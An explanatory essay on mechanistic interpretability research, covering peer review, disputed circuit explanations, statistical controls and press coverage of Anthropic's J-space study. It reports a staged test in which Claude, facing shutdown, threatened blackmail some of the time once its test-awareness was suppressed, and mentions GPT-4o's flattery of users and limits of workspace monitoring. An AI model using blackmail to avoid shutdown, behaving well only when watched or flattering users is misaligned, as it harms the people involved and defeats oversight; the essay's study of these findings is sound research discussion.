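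A citation doesn't show whether the person citing a paper agrees with it. Crosbie and Shutova cited the induction-heads paper to extend it, and Yin and Steinhardt cited it to dispute its usual reading, but each counts as one citation. Counting papers by topic is also difficult. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" returns many papers unrelated to neural networks, and that adding "neural networks" to the search leaves out relevant ones.

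### Why some academics remain sceptical

Some academics doubt the value of the whole field. Christopher Potts, who helped to build the AxBench test on which sparse autoencoders did badly, has also defended interpretability against such doubts. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the objections that come up most often:

| Objection | Potts's answer |
|---|---|
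| The best models are too complex for any useful explanation | People built these systems, which are closed and deterministic, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up |
| AI is engineering, and results matter more than understanding | Good causal theories eventually produce new techniques and products |
| Interpretability is only analysis | The best methods can also improve models, so this defines the field too narrowly |
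| It has not improved models | A 2013 study of image networks led to a better classifier, and induction heads inspired better state space models, an alternative to transformers |
| Simple methods with more computing power always win | Research on how transformers represent word order led to methods that scale better |

The answers about practical results are the most convincing because they include cases that others can check. The induction-heads case also shows that a finding can be useful even if its popular interpretation is wrong. Engineers can benefit from knowing that a model needs to look up and copy earlier tokens, whether or not this explains few-shot learning.

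The comparison with biology is weaker. Researchers can measure every number in an open model, but the sceptics argue that an accurate explanation might still be too long for anyone to use. Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks learn as interpretability. Under a definition this broad, almost any improvement in AI counts as evidence for the field, including many that didn't use research on circuits or features.

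Potts largely accepts a further objection that interpretability has done little for AI safety so far. The example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering towards its users in 2025. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, without using circuit analysis. If Potts's career depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would put most of the effort into adversarial tests of its behaviour, while making a serious long-term investment in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

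Potts advises the field to strengthen its theory, study phenomena that people care about, produce more practical improvements and depend less on AI safety for its purpose. This last change could also attract academics who do not share the worries about catastrophe that brought many of the field's newer members together.

### Ties between academics and labs

Potts wrote the essay for a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Goodfire and Anthropic organised in August 2025, and posted a draft publicly beforehand. By then the two groups had many other connections. David Bau and Eric Todd of Northeastern University, who had helped to discover function vectors, co-wrote the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues with other academics and lab researchers. Some researchers have moved between the two groups. Hoagy Cunningham and Subhash Kantamneni, for example, led studies of sparse autoencoders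 elsewhere before co-authoring Anthropic papers.

Yin and Steinhardt's study shows how such ties can help. They thanked Nanda, who co-wrote the 2022 induction-heads paper, for feedback, and they measured induction with software that Nanda had also co-written. Yin had helped organise a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability with Nanda, and a fellowship for research on existential risk from AI supported Yin's doctorate. They could ask someone they already knew to explain the original experiments, and their paper still rejected the popular account of induction heads.

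The same closeness can narrow the range of criticism. People who share software and definitions may also share mistakes. For example, an error in the standard test for induction heads would affect both the original finding and many of its replications. Students who hope for one of the few jobs at a lab also have a reason to choose topics its researchers like and to soften their objections. That influence would be hard to detect because its main effect would be to keep some papers from being written.

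Kantamneni later worked with Anthropic despite reporting negative results on sparse autoencoders, which is some evidence against the worst version of this worry. But outsiders lost an experienced critic in the move, since someone who co-writes a lab's papers can no longer review them independently. Criticism depends less on who employs the critics when they publish their code and use open models, as Yin and Steinhardt did, because others can then rerun the experiments.

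## Would peer review have caught the problems?

In 2024, Stephen Casper accused Anthropic of overselling its sparse autoencoders, in part by skipping peer review, which normally limits such problems. Peer review only helps if reviewers can tell sound interpretability research from unsound. They have toned down some exaggerated claims, but they have also accepted methods and explanations that failed later tests.

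### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how consistent its own reviewing is. In 2014 its program chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and gave each one to two separate committees. They analysed the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, repeated the experiment at a conference more than five times as large, without telling the committees, and analysed the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

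| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted (including withdrawals in 2021) | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected if committees decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |

Disagreement on a quarter of papers is substantial, because committees reject most submissions and so would often agree by chance. When one committee accepted a paper in 2021, the other also accepted it 49 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when the first rejected it. A single acceptance is therefore evidence that other experts would approve of a paper, but a second committee would be about as likely to reject it as to accept it.

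Many of these disagreements were harmless. When the 2021 chairs asked the people in charge of the split papers, they called the paper borderline in 48 per cent of their answers. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously.

Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into the paper's quality as its reviewers jointly saw it, the reviewer's general leniency and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, personal opinion accounted for half of the remaining variation. Scores had no correlation with citations seven years later among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. The two chairs concluded that reviewers had been good at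 identifying poor papers but bad at recognizing strong ones.

Neither experiment measured whether the accepted papers were correct. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that judged papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly and still be wrong.

### Saliency maps that ignored the model

One well-known failure in interpretability concerns saliency maps, which highlight pixels in an image. The simplest map is the gradient, which measures how much the score *S* for an answer would change if each pixel in the image *x* changed slightly:

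map = ∂S / ∂x

A variant called Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while it works backwards through the network. Another, Guided GradCAM, multiplies the resulting map by a coarser one called GradCAM. The paper that introduced GradCAM and Guided GradCAM passed review at ICCV, a leading computer-vision conference, in 2017.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on the model at all. They first replaced the model's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new model, which could only memorise the wrong labels. A map that explains what a model has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

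After the researchers destroyed everything the model had learned, the gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps as before. The maps from these two methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Guided Backpropagation had looked ground-breaking when it came out.

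A third group of methods gave mixed results. One of them multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. A black pixel has the value zero, so the product is zero whatever the weights are, and the shape of a white digit on a black background remains visible even in a random network. The signs of the products changed completely, but someone looking at the picture could easily miss this.

The tests were simple enough for any reviewer to request. Reviewers apparently found the pictures convincing, as other readers did. But the correction, the paper by Adebayo and colleagues, also passed peer review, at NeurIPS.

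### Two explanations of one network

A more recent case shows how little a careful reviewer can sometimes do. A tiny network learns to combine shuffles of five people in five seats. There are 120 such shuffles. The network receives two and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Researchers can test it on all 14,400 possible inputs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can give each shuffle *a* a matrix ρ(a), so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where *ab* is the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores every possible answer *c*:

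score(c) = trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and here it is largest when *c* is the right answer. The same method can add hours on a clock if each hour stands for a rotation of 30 degrees. The trace is then twice the cosine of the angle between *c* and the true sum. For 3 + 4, the trace is 2 when *c* is 7, 1.73 when *c* is 8 and −2 when *c* is 1.

The evidence looked strong. Two scoring patterns of this kind explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing the components that the theory relied on destroyed the network's performance, while removing the rest did not reduce it.

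In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case with single numbers. In their account, a neuron checks one fact about the answer, such as whether the person in seat 1 ends up in seat 5. If the first shuffle moves this person to seat *k*, and the second moves whoever is in seat *m* to seat 5, the person reaches seat 5 only if *k* and *m* are the same. The neuron adds a number for *k* (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) to the negative of the number for *m*, so the total is zero exactly when the seats match. The answers for all 25 pairs of starting and final seats identify the combined shuffle.

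Stander's group found patterns of this general kind in over 99 per cent of the neurons in 228 networks. They also tested their theory by altering the networks. For example, it implied that a network would do better if its neurons turned negative totals into positive ones instead of zero, and it did. They argued that most of the first team's evidence fitted the Stander group's theory equally well. ICML accepted the first team's paper in 2023 and the Stander group's in 2024.

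Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then showed in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that each team had been partly right. Both had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. In the combined account, the matrices matter because they rearrange a small fixed set of vectors, which also produces the seat-like patterns.

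Wu and colleagues tested explanations by trying to turn them into mathematical guarantees. They built an idealised network that followed an explanation exactly and calculated two numbers for each input:

- the margin, by which the idealised network's score for the right answer beats its score for any other
- the deviation, the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones in a way that favours a wrong answer

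If the margin is larger than the deviation for an input, the real network must answer it correctly, so the share of inputs where this holds is a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The theory from Stander's group gave no guarantee for any of the 100 networks. The new theory guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. It gave no guarantee for roughly half of the 100, and the team claims to understand only the other half.

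A failed guarantee does not refute an explanation, because the researchers may have translated it into mathematics badly. Another result is more worrying for peer review. Wu's group repeated some of Stander's interventions on a network to which the seat theory could not apply, and the effects were in the same direction. Although the interventions had seemed to confirm the theory, they were of little use for distinguishing it from a false one. A reviewer would have had to train networks and run new experiments to discover this.

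Researchers could settle the question because the networks were small and the code was public. The first team also helped its critics. Stander's group thanked Bilal Chughtai for discussions and Neel Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him. Stander's group concluded that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult" to do interpretability research and be confident in the result.

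### What reviewers of the "Mary" circuit changed

Reviewers did better with a paper that Kevin Wang and four colleagues submitted to ICLR 2023. They had studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and traced the answer, "Mary", to a circuit of attention heads. Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object.

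A critical reviewer noticed that the draft misdescribed the task. The draft implied that the model should predict "Mary", but the experiments measured only whether the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John". A model that gave "Mary" 2 per cent and "John" 1 per cent would have passed.

The reviewer also questioned the comparison between the circuit and the whole model, which used the average score gap between two candidate names. Suppose the model scores "Mary" 3 points above the other name on each of two prompts, while the circuit alone scores it 1 point above on the first and 5 on the second. Both averages are 3, so the circuit appears to match the model perfectly, although it is off by 2 points on each prompt. The actual circuit matches the model well on average but much less closely on individual prompts.

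The program chairs asked for a stronger and more critical discussion of limitations and told the authors to justify their claims or weaken them. The authors corrected the definition and softened several other strong statements. A researcher who had helped them reply to the reviewers had a better opinion of peer review afterward.

The reviewers did not establish that the circuit was complete. Causal scrubbing, a method the paper inspired, later suggested that the circuit left out something important, but the reviewers could not have asked for this test because it did not exist yet.

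Some of Casper's complaints about Anthropic's 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet resemble the problems these reviewers caught. A close reader of the draft could have noticed that it left out research on interpretability illusions, or that a general claim rested largely on hand-picked examples. Reviewers would have been much less likely to discover that standard interpretability scores barely distinguish trained networks from random ones, because it took a separate study to show this. Anthropic's invited commentators can ask for the same changes as conference reviewers, but the company decides whether to make them.

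### An audit of ten papers

Reviewers mostly enforce their field's existing standards. Lin and Liu argued in *Position* (May 2026) that interpretability lacks an important standard for stating the assumptions behind causal claims, and that papers seldom state them.

In activation patching, researchers often take a change in the output as a sign that the patched component is normally responsible for the behavior being studied. This assumes that the patch did not switch on a different route that is usually inactive, but Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that it can. Lin and Liu want researchers to state such assumptions so that readers can dispute them, as economists normally do when they claim that one thing causes another.

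The study covered ten well-known papers from four areas of the field, and one coder answered four questions about each. Eight had appeared at conferences or workshops. The other two were Anthropic's sparse autoencoder articles from 2023 and 2024.

| Question | Eight conference and workshop papers | Two Anthropic articles |
|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and name its basis? | 2 make one without a basis, 6 only imply one | Both only imply one |
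| Does the main text state the assumptions? | 6 in part, 2 not at all | Neither |
| Does the paper test whether an assumption could be false? | 3 in part, 5 not at all | Neither |
| Does it treat a good score as proof of a cause? | 3 yes, 3 in part, 2 no | Both |

The last question covers what Lin and Liu call "validation metric substitution". A researcher might show that steering with a feature changes the output, then treat this as evidence that the feature is one of the model's basic units. Steering shows that the feature has an effect, but a different dictionary might divide the same activations differently. One team found that about a third of the features in a large sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

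The Anthropic articles received the worst possible answers to the last three questions. A paper on automated circuit discovery that NeurIPS accepted in 2023 received the same answers to all four, so it too had left its assumptions unstated despite peer review. The only two papers that clearly distinguished good scores from proof were studies of how such methods fail.

Two articles are too few to show that reviewed papers do better, although the table seems to favour them. Four of the ten papers did not discuss their assumptions. If review made no difference, the chance that both Anthropic articles would be among those four is 4/10 × 3/9, or about 13 per cent. Both articles are also about sparse autoencoders, so their topic could explain their results as well as the lack of review could. Lin and Liu also write that the 2023 article examined features in GPT-2, but it studied a one-layer model.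 This error lowers confidence in their other judgements.

A second round, with two coders and 30 papers, adds less evidence than you would expect from a sample that size. None of the papers appeared to have a section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 substituted a score for proof, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not know what the main text contained. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions, with agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

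### The dead salmon

Other critics want researchers to use statistical controls as well as state their assumptions. Their favourite example is a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests on noise will produce about 50 false alarms.

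Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar demonstration in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They gave random weights to BERT, an older language model from Google, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Although the model had learned nothing, some patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations, but not the probe's success. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "awful" goes with bad reviews. The fair comparison is with the same probe on a random network, not with guessing. Researchers can repeat the analysis on several random networks and calculate:

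p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If the trained model beats all 20 random versions, *p* is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. Other controls include shuffling the labels, resetting one part of the network and using a half-trained version. Several need at most one extra run of the model, so the extra computation is a poor excuse for leaving them out.

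Méloux and colleagues call this a low bar, because several incompatible explanations might all clear it. For example, a model might have two components, A and B, each of which is enough to produce an answer. If researchers remove everything except A, the model still works, so A looks like the circuit. The same is true of B. Repeating either experiment with more data would not settle the matter. Researchers would have to test something different, such as what happens when A and B push towards different answers.

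The authors express this as a problem of statistical inference. An explanation *e* predicts the answers to a set of questions about a network, and its error is:

L(e) = average over all questions of the gap between the network's answer and e's prediction

The evidence identifies an explanation only if that explanation has a lower error than every alternative. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, researchers should report all of them. They should also state which questions they asked, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error, because each choice can change which explanation fits best.

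This describes the dispute over shuffles better than the salmon example does. Stander's group argued that most of the first team's evidence fitted both explanations, so a comparison with a random network would not have decided between them. It had to look for results that only one explanation predicted, such as the improvement when neurons turned negative totals into positive ones. Some researchers expect better methods to solve such problems without a general statistical framework. Méloux's group replies that most of the fixes so far, such as random baselines, are statistical controls that people introduced one at a time. It also exempts exploratory work meant to suggest hypotheses, which would cover much of what labs post as informal notes but not a headline claim about how Claude thinks.

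### A proposal for continuous review

The third paper on shuffles came out 20 months after the first. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) cite this dispute as a reason to keep reviewing papers after a conference has accepted them. Most of them work at the company Martian. One coauthor, Fazl Barez, also led the survey that marks unreviewed sources in green.

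One proposal is a website where anyone could comment on a single figure or claim at any time, and post failed replications, small corrections and unfinished experiments. Such results already exist, but they are scattered across forums, chat servers and posts on X. The site would link each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. If an assumption proved false, the site would lower the estimated strength of every claim that depended on it and alert the people following those claims. Over time, users would turn common lessons into guidelines for professional auditors.

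An audit might catch the error in this invented medical example. Researchers claim to have found the components that a model uses to recognise heart attacks, because patching them raises the probability of the label "urgent". The patch changes the probabilities of "urgent", "not urgent" and all other words from 30, 30 and 40 per cent to 45, 45 and 10 per cent. The probability of "urgent" has risen by half, but "not urgent" is still just as likely. An auditor who compared the two labels would reject the claim.

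Volunteers would do most of the reviewing on Lan and colleagues' site. Lan and colleagues admit that checking other people's research brings little prestige, so they would give reviewers public profiles that could help them find jobs, much as programmers show their code on GitHub. AI agents would trace chains of evidence and rerun code, and people would check the agents' conclusions. The site has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues plan surveys and workshops to find out whether anyone wants it. The journal Distill also reviewed papers in public, with more help from its editors, and it closed partly because those editors had burned out.

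The guidelines also probably would not have prevented the dispute that motivates them. Lan and colleagues blame it on inconsistent methods, but all three teams used the same task and the same type of network. The first two teams had also tested their explanations by removing parts of their networks, one of the checks the guidelines recommend. A new idea and months of specialised work settled the dispute, and the site might attract such contributions but could not guarantee them.

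Labs would not have to respond to criticism that volunteers post on the site. The proposal lists enforcement as an unsolved problem, along with who would govern the guidelines and how to check the largest models. Volunteers could point out a missing control in a paper about Claude, but only Anthropic could run it. A conference can refuse to publish authors who ignore their reviewers, but the site could not stop a company from publishing its own research.

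## How do the press, investors and officials read these findings?

Most people who hear about a lab's finding never see the paper or the arguments over it. They read a headline or summary, or listen to a podcast, and each writer along the way decides which qualifications to keep. Anthropic's workspace release of July 2026 is a useful case because many outlets covered it and Anthropic published its own simplified version the same day.

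### From the paper to the blog post

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They call their lens incomplete and note that global workspace theory is not universally accepted. They also do "not feel comfortable" claiming that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch a misaligned model. A bad habit that training has reinforced often enough might bypass the J-space, and a plan might depend on a concept with no single-token name.

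Anthropic's blog post kept the first two qualifications, and gave the one about experience both in the introduction and near the end. It described the disputed theory as "a prominent theory in neuroscience". Before any journalist was involved, Anthropic had already left out the warning about monitoring, the qualification that matters most for safety. Instead, the post called the lens imperfect but said Anthropic was optimistic that it could catch safety problems that other monitoring might miss.

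The blog post also uses more human language than the paper. The paper mostly describes the J-space as a "privileged set" of representations, while the post describes a word in the J-space as one Claude has "on its mind" and says the findings have changed Anthropic's understanding of "how Claude's mind works". Anthropic had therefore already used the word "mind" when Tahir (2026), in *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI*, put it in a headline for the Pakistani newspaper The News International. Tahir did strengthen Anthropic's claim about its understanding, replacing "changed" with "fundamentally shifted".

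### What the reports kept

Five accounts presented the paper to very different audiences. Axios reported the release on the day. The computing site Tom's Hardware covered it in *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'*. On Slashdot, a discussion site for programmers, a user called oumuamua posted a summary with a passage from the technology outlet VentureBeat, under the title *A Silent Workspace In Claude Mirrors Key Features of Human Consciousness*. Two days after the release, the Chinese business site Huxiu republished an analysis from a WeChat account, *Anthropic的最新研究，真的说明Claude有内心世界吗？* (2026), whose title means "Does Anthropic's latest research really show that Claude has an inner world?" Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, and Caravello, both lawyers at the American firm Paul, Weiss, discussed the paper on the firm's podcast in *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*.

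| | No evidence of experience | Lens is imperfect | Monitoring is not enough | Experts outside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Invited commentaries, published alongside |
| Blog post | Yes | Yes | No | Links to the commentaries |
| Axios | Yes | No | No | None |
| Tom's Hardware | As the site's own verdict | Yes | Yes | Neel Nanda's invited commentary |
| oumuamua, with VentureBeat passage | No | No | No | None |
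| Huxiu | Yes, but dismissed as a shield | No | No | None |
| Forrest and Caravello | Yes | Yes | In part | None, but they rely on an IBM article |

Later accounts preserved the caveat about experience best. It is short, appeared near the top of the blog post, and answers the question most readers would ask first. Those accounts preserved the technical caveats less well, although these are more useful for judging how far to trust the lens.

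None of the five accounts quotes a new interview with an independent expert. Tom's Hardware cited Nanda's commentary without mentioning that Anthropic had commissioned it, so readers could easily have assumed it was unprompted.

The VentureBeat passage omits a different qualification. It describes "a structure that looks unsettlingly like the one we use to think", as if neuroscientists agreed on what that structure is. One Slashdot reader replied that no discovery of how we think has been made public.

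### When a caveat survives and still fails

Readers can read the caveat and still misunderstand the findings. Bergmann (2026) observed in an IBM explainer, *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, that both admirers and critics often thought Anthropic was claiming that its models are conscious.

The headlines probably contributed. The consumer technology site Tom's Guide announced a "brain space" in *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'*. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, went further with *Claude的脑子里，也长出了一块「意识」*, which means roughly that a piece of "consciousness" has grown in Claude's brain too. The site then overcorrected in its summary, telling readers that Anthropic had stressed how far AI still is from real consciousness. Anthropic had not said that; in its blog post, it doubted that any experiment could settle whether Claude has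 experiences.

Other outlets were more restrained. The Washington Examiner's headline, *AI-model Claude has 'internal neural patterns'*, is accurate and understated, although the article calls the discovery a new frontier in the conversation about AI consciousness. Axios noted that the word "conscious" appears more than 200 times in the paper, but made clear that Anthropic doesn't call its models conscious. The count reflects how much the paper borrows from the science of consciousness, but it also includes the passages in which the researchers decline to say whether Claude has experiences.

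Anthropic takes its vocabulary from consciousness research, compares Claude to people who cannot stop thinking of a white bear, and then adds an honest disclaimer. Huxiu's writer thinks this combination is deliberate. The writer argues that readers absorb the associations from the first nine tenths of the text, and that the disclaimer protects the company without changing what readers believe. The writer also sees a commercial motive, since competitors can match a product's speed or accuracy, but no benchmark can refute the suggestion that the product has an inner life.

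The law firm's podcast offers some support for the part about readers. Scott Caravello correctly told listeners that Anthropic was drawing an analogy about function and making no claim about whether it feels like anything to be Claude. Forrest accepted this but replied that the workspace resembled "at least a precondition of consciousness". Later, Forrest discussed the paper's finding that reactions such as empathy appear in the J-space after Claude is trained as an assistant, and said that empathy "seems to me to be some form of phenomenal consciousness".

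That inference goes well beyond the evidence. When a word connected with empathy tops the lens's list, it shows that the concept is available to the model, not that the model feels anything. Forrest had heard this caveat a few minutes earlier and knew the paper well enough to discuss its experiments. Still, one listener's thinking aloud can't establish what most readers conclude. It also doesn't show that Anthropic intended the effect, since the company could hardly have tested a theory of conscious access without mentioning consciousness.

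Caravello also called the finding the last nail in the coffin of the idea that these systems are "just predicting the next word". Huxiu's writer, who distrusts Anthropic's motives, drew nearly the same conclusion about the claim that language models only count word frequencies. The experiments do rule out the crudest version of that claim, because Claude uses intermediate concepts that appear in neither the question nor the answer. But a model can use such concepts to predict the next word. Caravello and Huxiu's writer both treat a finding about how Claude produces its output as a finding about what Claude is.

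### How the safety results changed

The most important safety result came from a staged test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude didn't blackmail the executive, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it had written anything. When the researchers removed the patterns connected with being tested, Claude threatened blackmail "some of the time". Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

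The accounts differ in exactly the details that determine how alarming this is:

- Forrest and Caravello kept the most important one, saying that the good behaviour seemed to depend "at least partly" on knowing that it was being watched.
- Huxiu dropped "some of the time". In its version, researchers removed the patterns and Claude really did start to threaten the executive.
- Tom's Hardware reported that Claude became much more likely to "fall for blackmail and baiting attempts", which makes the would-be blackmailer sound like the victim.

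Huxiu's writer also accused Anthropic of burying this result under entertaining material, such as the appearance of "damn" in the J-space when Claude failed to suppress a thought. The charge is weak, because Anthropic made the blackmail test the first example in the blog post's section on monitoring and introduced the result with the word "Concerningly". The researchers also mention it in the paper's introduction. The writer wrongly describes the book-length paper as short and gives it a subtitle about introspection that it doesn't have. But the writer was right that this result, which casts doubt on a standard way of testing AI systems, got less attention than the question of whether Claude has a mind.

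The claims about monitoring grew stronger as they passed from one company to another. Researchers had been reading the intermediate stages of a language model's vectors for years, with the logit lens, probes and sparse autoencoders, and Gurnee and colleagues present their own lens as a refinement of the logit lens. Bergmann nevertheless wrote that until now "we couldn't make sense of the vector's intermediate stages." The podcast then took several of its conclusions about safety from IBM. Caravello quoted IBM's description of the lens as an "objective window" into the model's thought process, and its remark that people no longer have to take a language model at its word. Caravello said that a model faking the contents of its workspace would be like a patient faking a CAT scan while it was happening.

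The paper gives reasons to doubt the comparison to a CAT scan. Claude can put a concept into its J-space on request, and training it to give ethical reflections made words like "honest" and "integrity" appear there. Removing those words made the model less honest again, so they did affect its behavior, but the experiment also shows that developers can change what the lens displays. Some of Claude's computation also never enters the J-space, whereas a CAT scan covers the organ the doctor wants to see. Forrest told listeners that plenty of things slip through. Of the five, only Tom's Hardware quoted the researchers' refusal to call monitoring sufficient, which is in the paper but not in the blog post.

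That article shows that a journalist can improve on the company's own summary by reading the source. The writer, Jon Martindale, accused Anthropic of "layering marketing language" over an interesting development and concluded that the J-space was not an emerging consciousness. He didn't mention that Anthropic had also declined to claim that Claude has experiences, so readers could credit that caution to him alone.

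Slashdot readers argued about the evidence better than most of the articles did. One pointed out that closed models make results hard to reproduce, and another replied by citing Nanda's partial replication on Qwen. A third, citing Nanda's commentary as proof, wrote that peer reviewers would have rejected the paper or demanded changes because its title rests on a comparison with a global workspace that the evidence doesn't support. Someone else then quoted the full passage, which included a qualification the sceptic had left out: Nanda declines to judge the comparison.

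### May 2024: a smaller version of the same pattern

When Anthropic released its sparse autoencoder results for Claude 3 Sonnet, the New York Times and Wired both described AI as a black box. The Times headline was "A.I.'s Black Boxes Just Got a Little Less Mysterious", and Wired's was "AI Is a Black Box. Anthropic Figured Out a Way to Look Inside". The Times qualified its claim with "a little". Wired's headline is true if "look inside" means seeing some of a model's features, but a reader could take it to mean that researchers can now see everything inside the model.

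Chris Olah told the Times that there were many other challenges ahead, but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Depending on which half is quoted, the remark can read as a caution or as news of a breakthrough. Specialists probably took it to mean that superposition no longer looked like a reason for the whole approach to fail. Few newspaper readers would have known that, or how much of the model's activations the autoencoders had left unexplained.

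### Andreessen Horowitz and the "resolved" black box

Investors' reactions to such findings are harder to determine. In a column for The Standard in Hong Kong, the start-up founder Allen Au (Au, in *Inside AIs mind Anthropic decodes J space*) wrote that markets had immediately reacted to the workspace release with a "wow", and joked that nobody should spoil the party because it needs the hype. He also credited the researchers with responsibly saying that they had not found feelings. Anthropic's shares were not yet trading in July 2026, so there was no share price to show the effect.

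The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs AI companies and has opposed rules that could restrict open models. In written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, it said that supporters of safety rules often mention the "black box" nature of AI, but claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", ensuring the integrity of open-source models. The firm's founders and other technologists made much the same claim in a letter to President Biden in November 2023.

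The claim was false, because no lab had explained how a large language model reaches its answers in general, and none has done so since. Even if it had been true, the conclusion about open models wouldn't have followed. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so understanding the original doesn't guarantee the integrity of the retrained copies.

Stephen Casper brought up the firm's statement in 2024 while criticising Anthropic's publicity, and a dispute followed about who was to blame. Casper thought broad headline claims like those in Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet contributed to the misconception. He also thought it was reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, making their words harder to misuse for people with an interest in doing so, but conceded that this could take a lot of effort and might not be worth it.

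Defenders of Anthropic replied that its researchers had always been clear about how much remained to be done. One went further and argued that the firm was simply telling governments something untrue and had not been misled by hype.

The dates support the defenders on one point. The paper that Casper criticised came out in May 2024, so it can't have inspired the House of Lords committee's report, published that February, or the letter to Biden, which was three months older than the report. Anthropic's first article on sparse autoencoders was a month old when the founders signed the letter. Both that article and the paper by Cunningham's group covered only small models, and neither group claimed to have explained a commercial system.

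Anthropic's publicity was nevertheless optimistic at the time. In October 2023 it announced that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was engineering rather than science, and Olah said something similar on social media. A hurried lobbyist could mistake this for a claim that the problem was solved, but knowing how to approach a problem is far from solving it. Most of the blame belongs to Andreessen Horowitz, because a firm that gives evidence to a parliament is responsible for checking it. Casper's advice is still sensible, since a lab that knows investors and lobbyists will quote it can put the main limitation in the same sentence as the main result.

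Whether any official believed the claim is unknown. Politicians hear from many witnesses, and researchers publicly contradicted this one.

### Does the language of the brain persuade people?

A comparison with the brain might make a finding more convincing than the experiments alone would. Psychologists have tested a related effect, but all the studies below asked people to judge explanations or news about human beings, not findings about AI.

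In 2008, Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological phenomena, each with a good or bad explanation. One phenomenon was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside their own point of view. The bad one was circular, and said in effect that people misjudge what others know. Half the explanations also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the logic.

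The 81 participants without training in the subject rated each explanation from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying). Irrelevant neuroscience raised their average rating of the bad explanations from about −0.7 to about 0.2. It had a similar effect on 22 students taking a cognitive neuroscience course. It did not raise the 48 experts' ratings of the bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of the good ones.

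Pictures of brains seemed at first to have the same power, but later experiments found little or no effect. Also in 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel showed students invented news articles, one of which argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activities use the same part of the brain. The students thought the reasoning was better when the article came with a brain image than with a bar chart or no picture. The result became popular, but in 2013 Robert Michael and colleagues reported ten attempts to repeat it, with almost 2,000 participants. Combining the new data with the old, they estimated that a brain image raises agreement by about 0.07 points on a four-point scale, with a margin of error that reached zero.

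The effect of words has held up better. In four experiments with 385 students, Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) again found that superfluous neuroscience made explanations more appealing. Adding a brain image to the text made no further difference. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 60 experiments from 28 publications, Bennett and McLaughlin found a small overall effect that varied a great deal between studies. The effect was stronger for text than for images, and stronger when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they rated how convincing something was.

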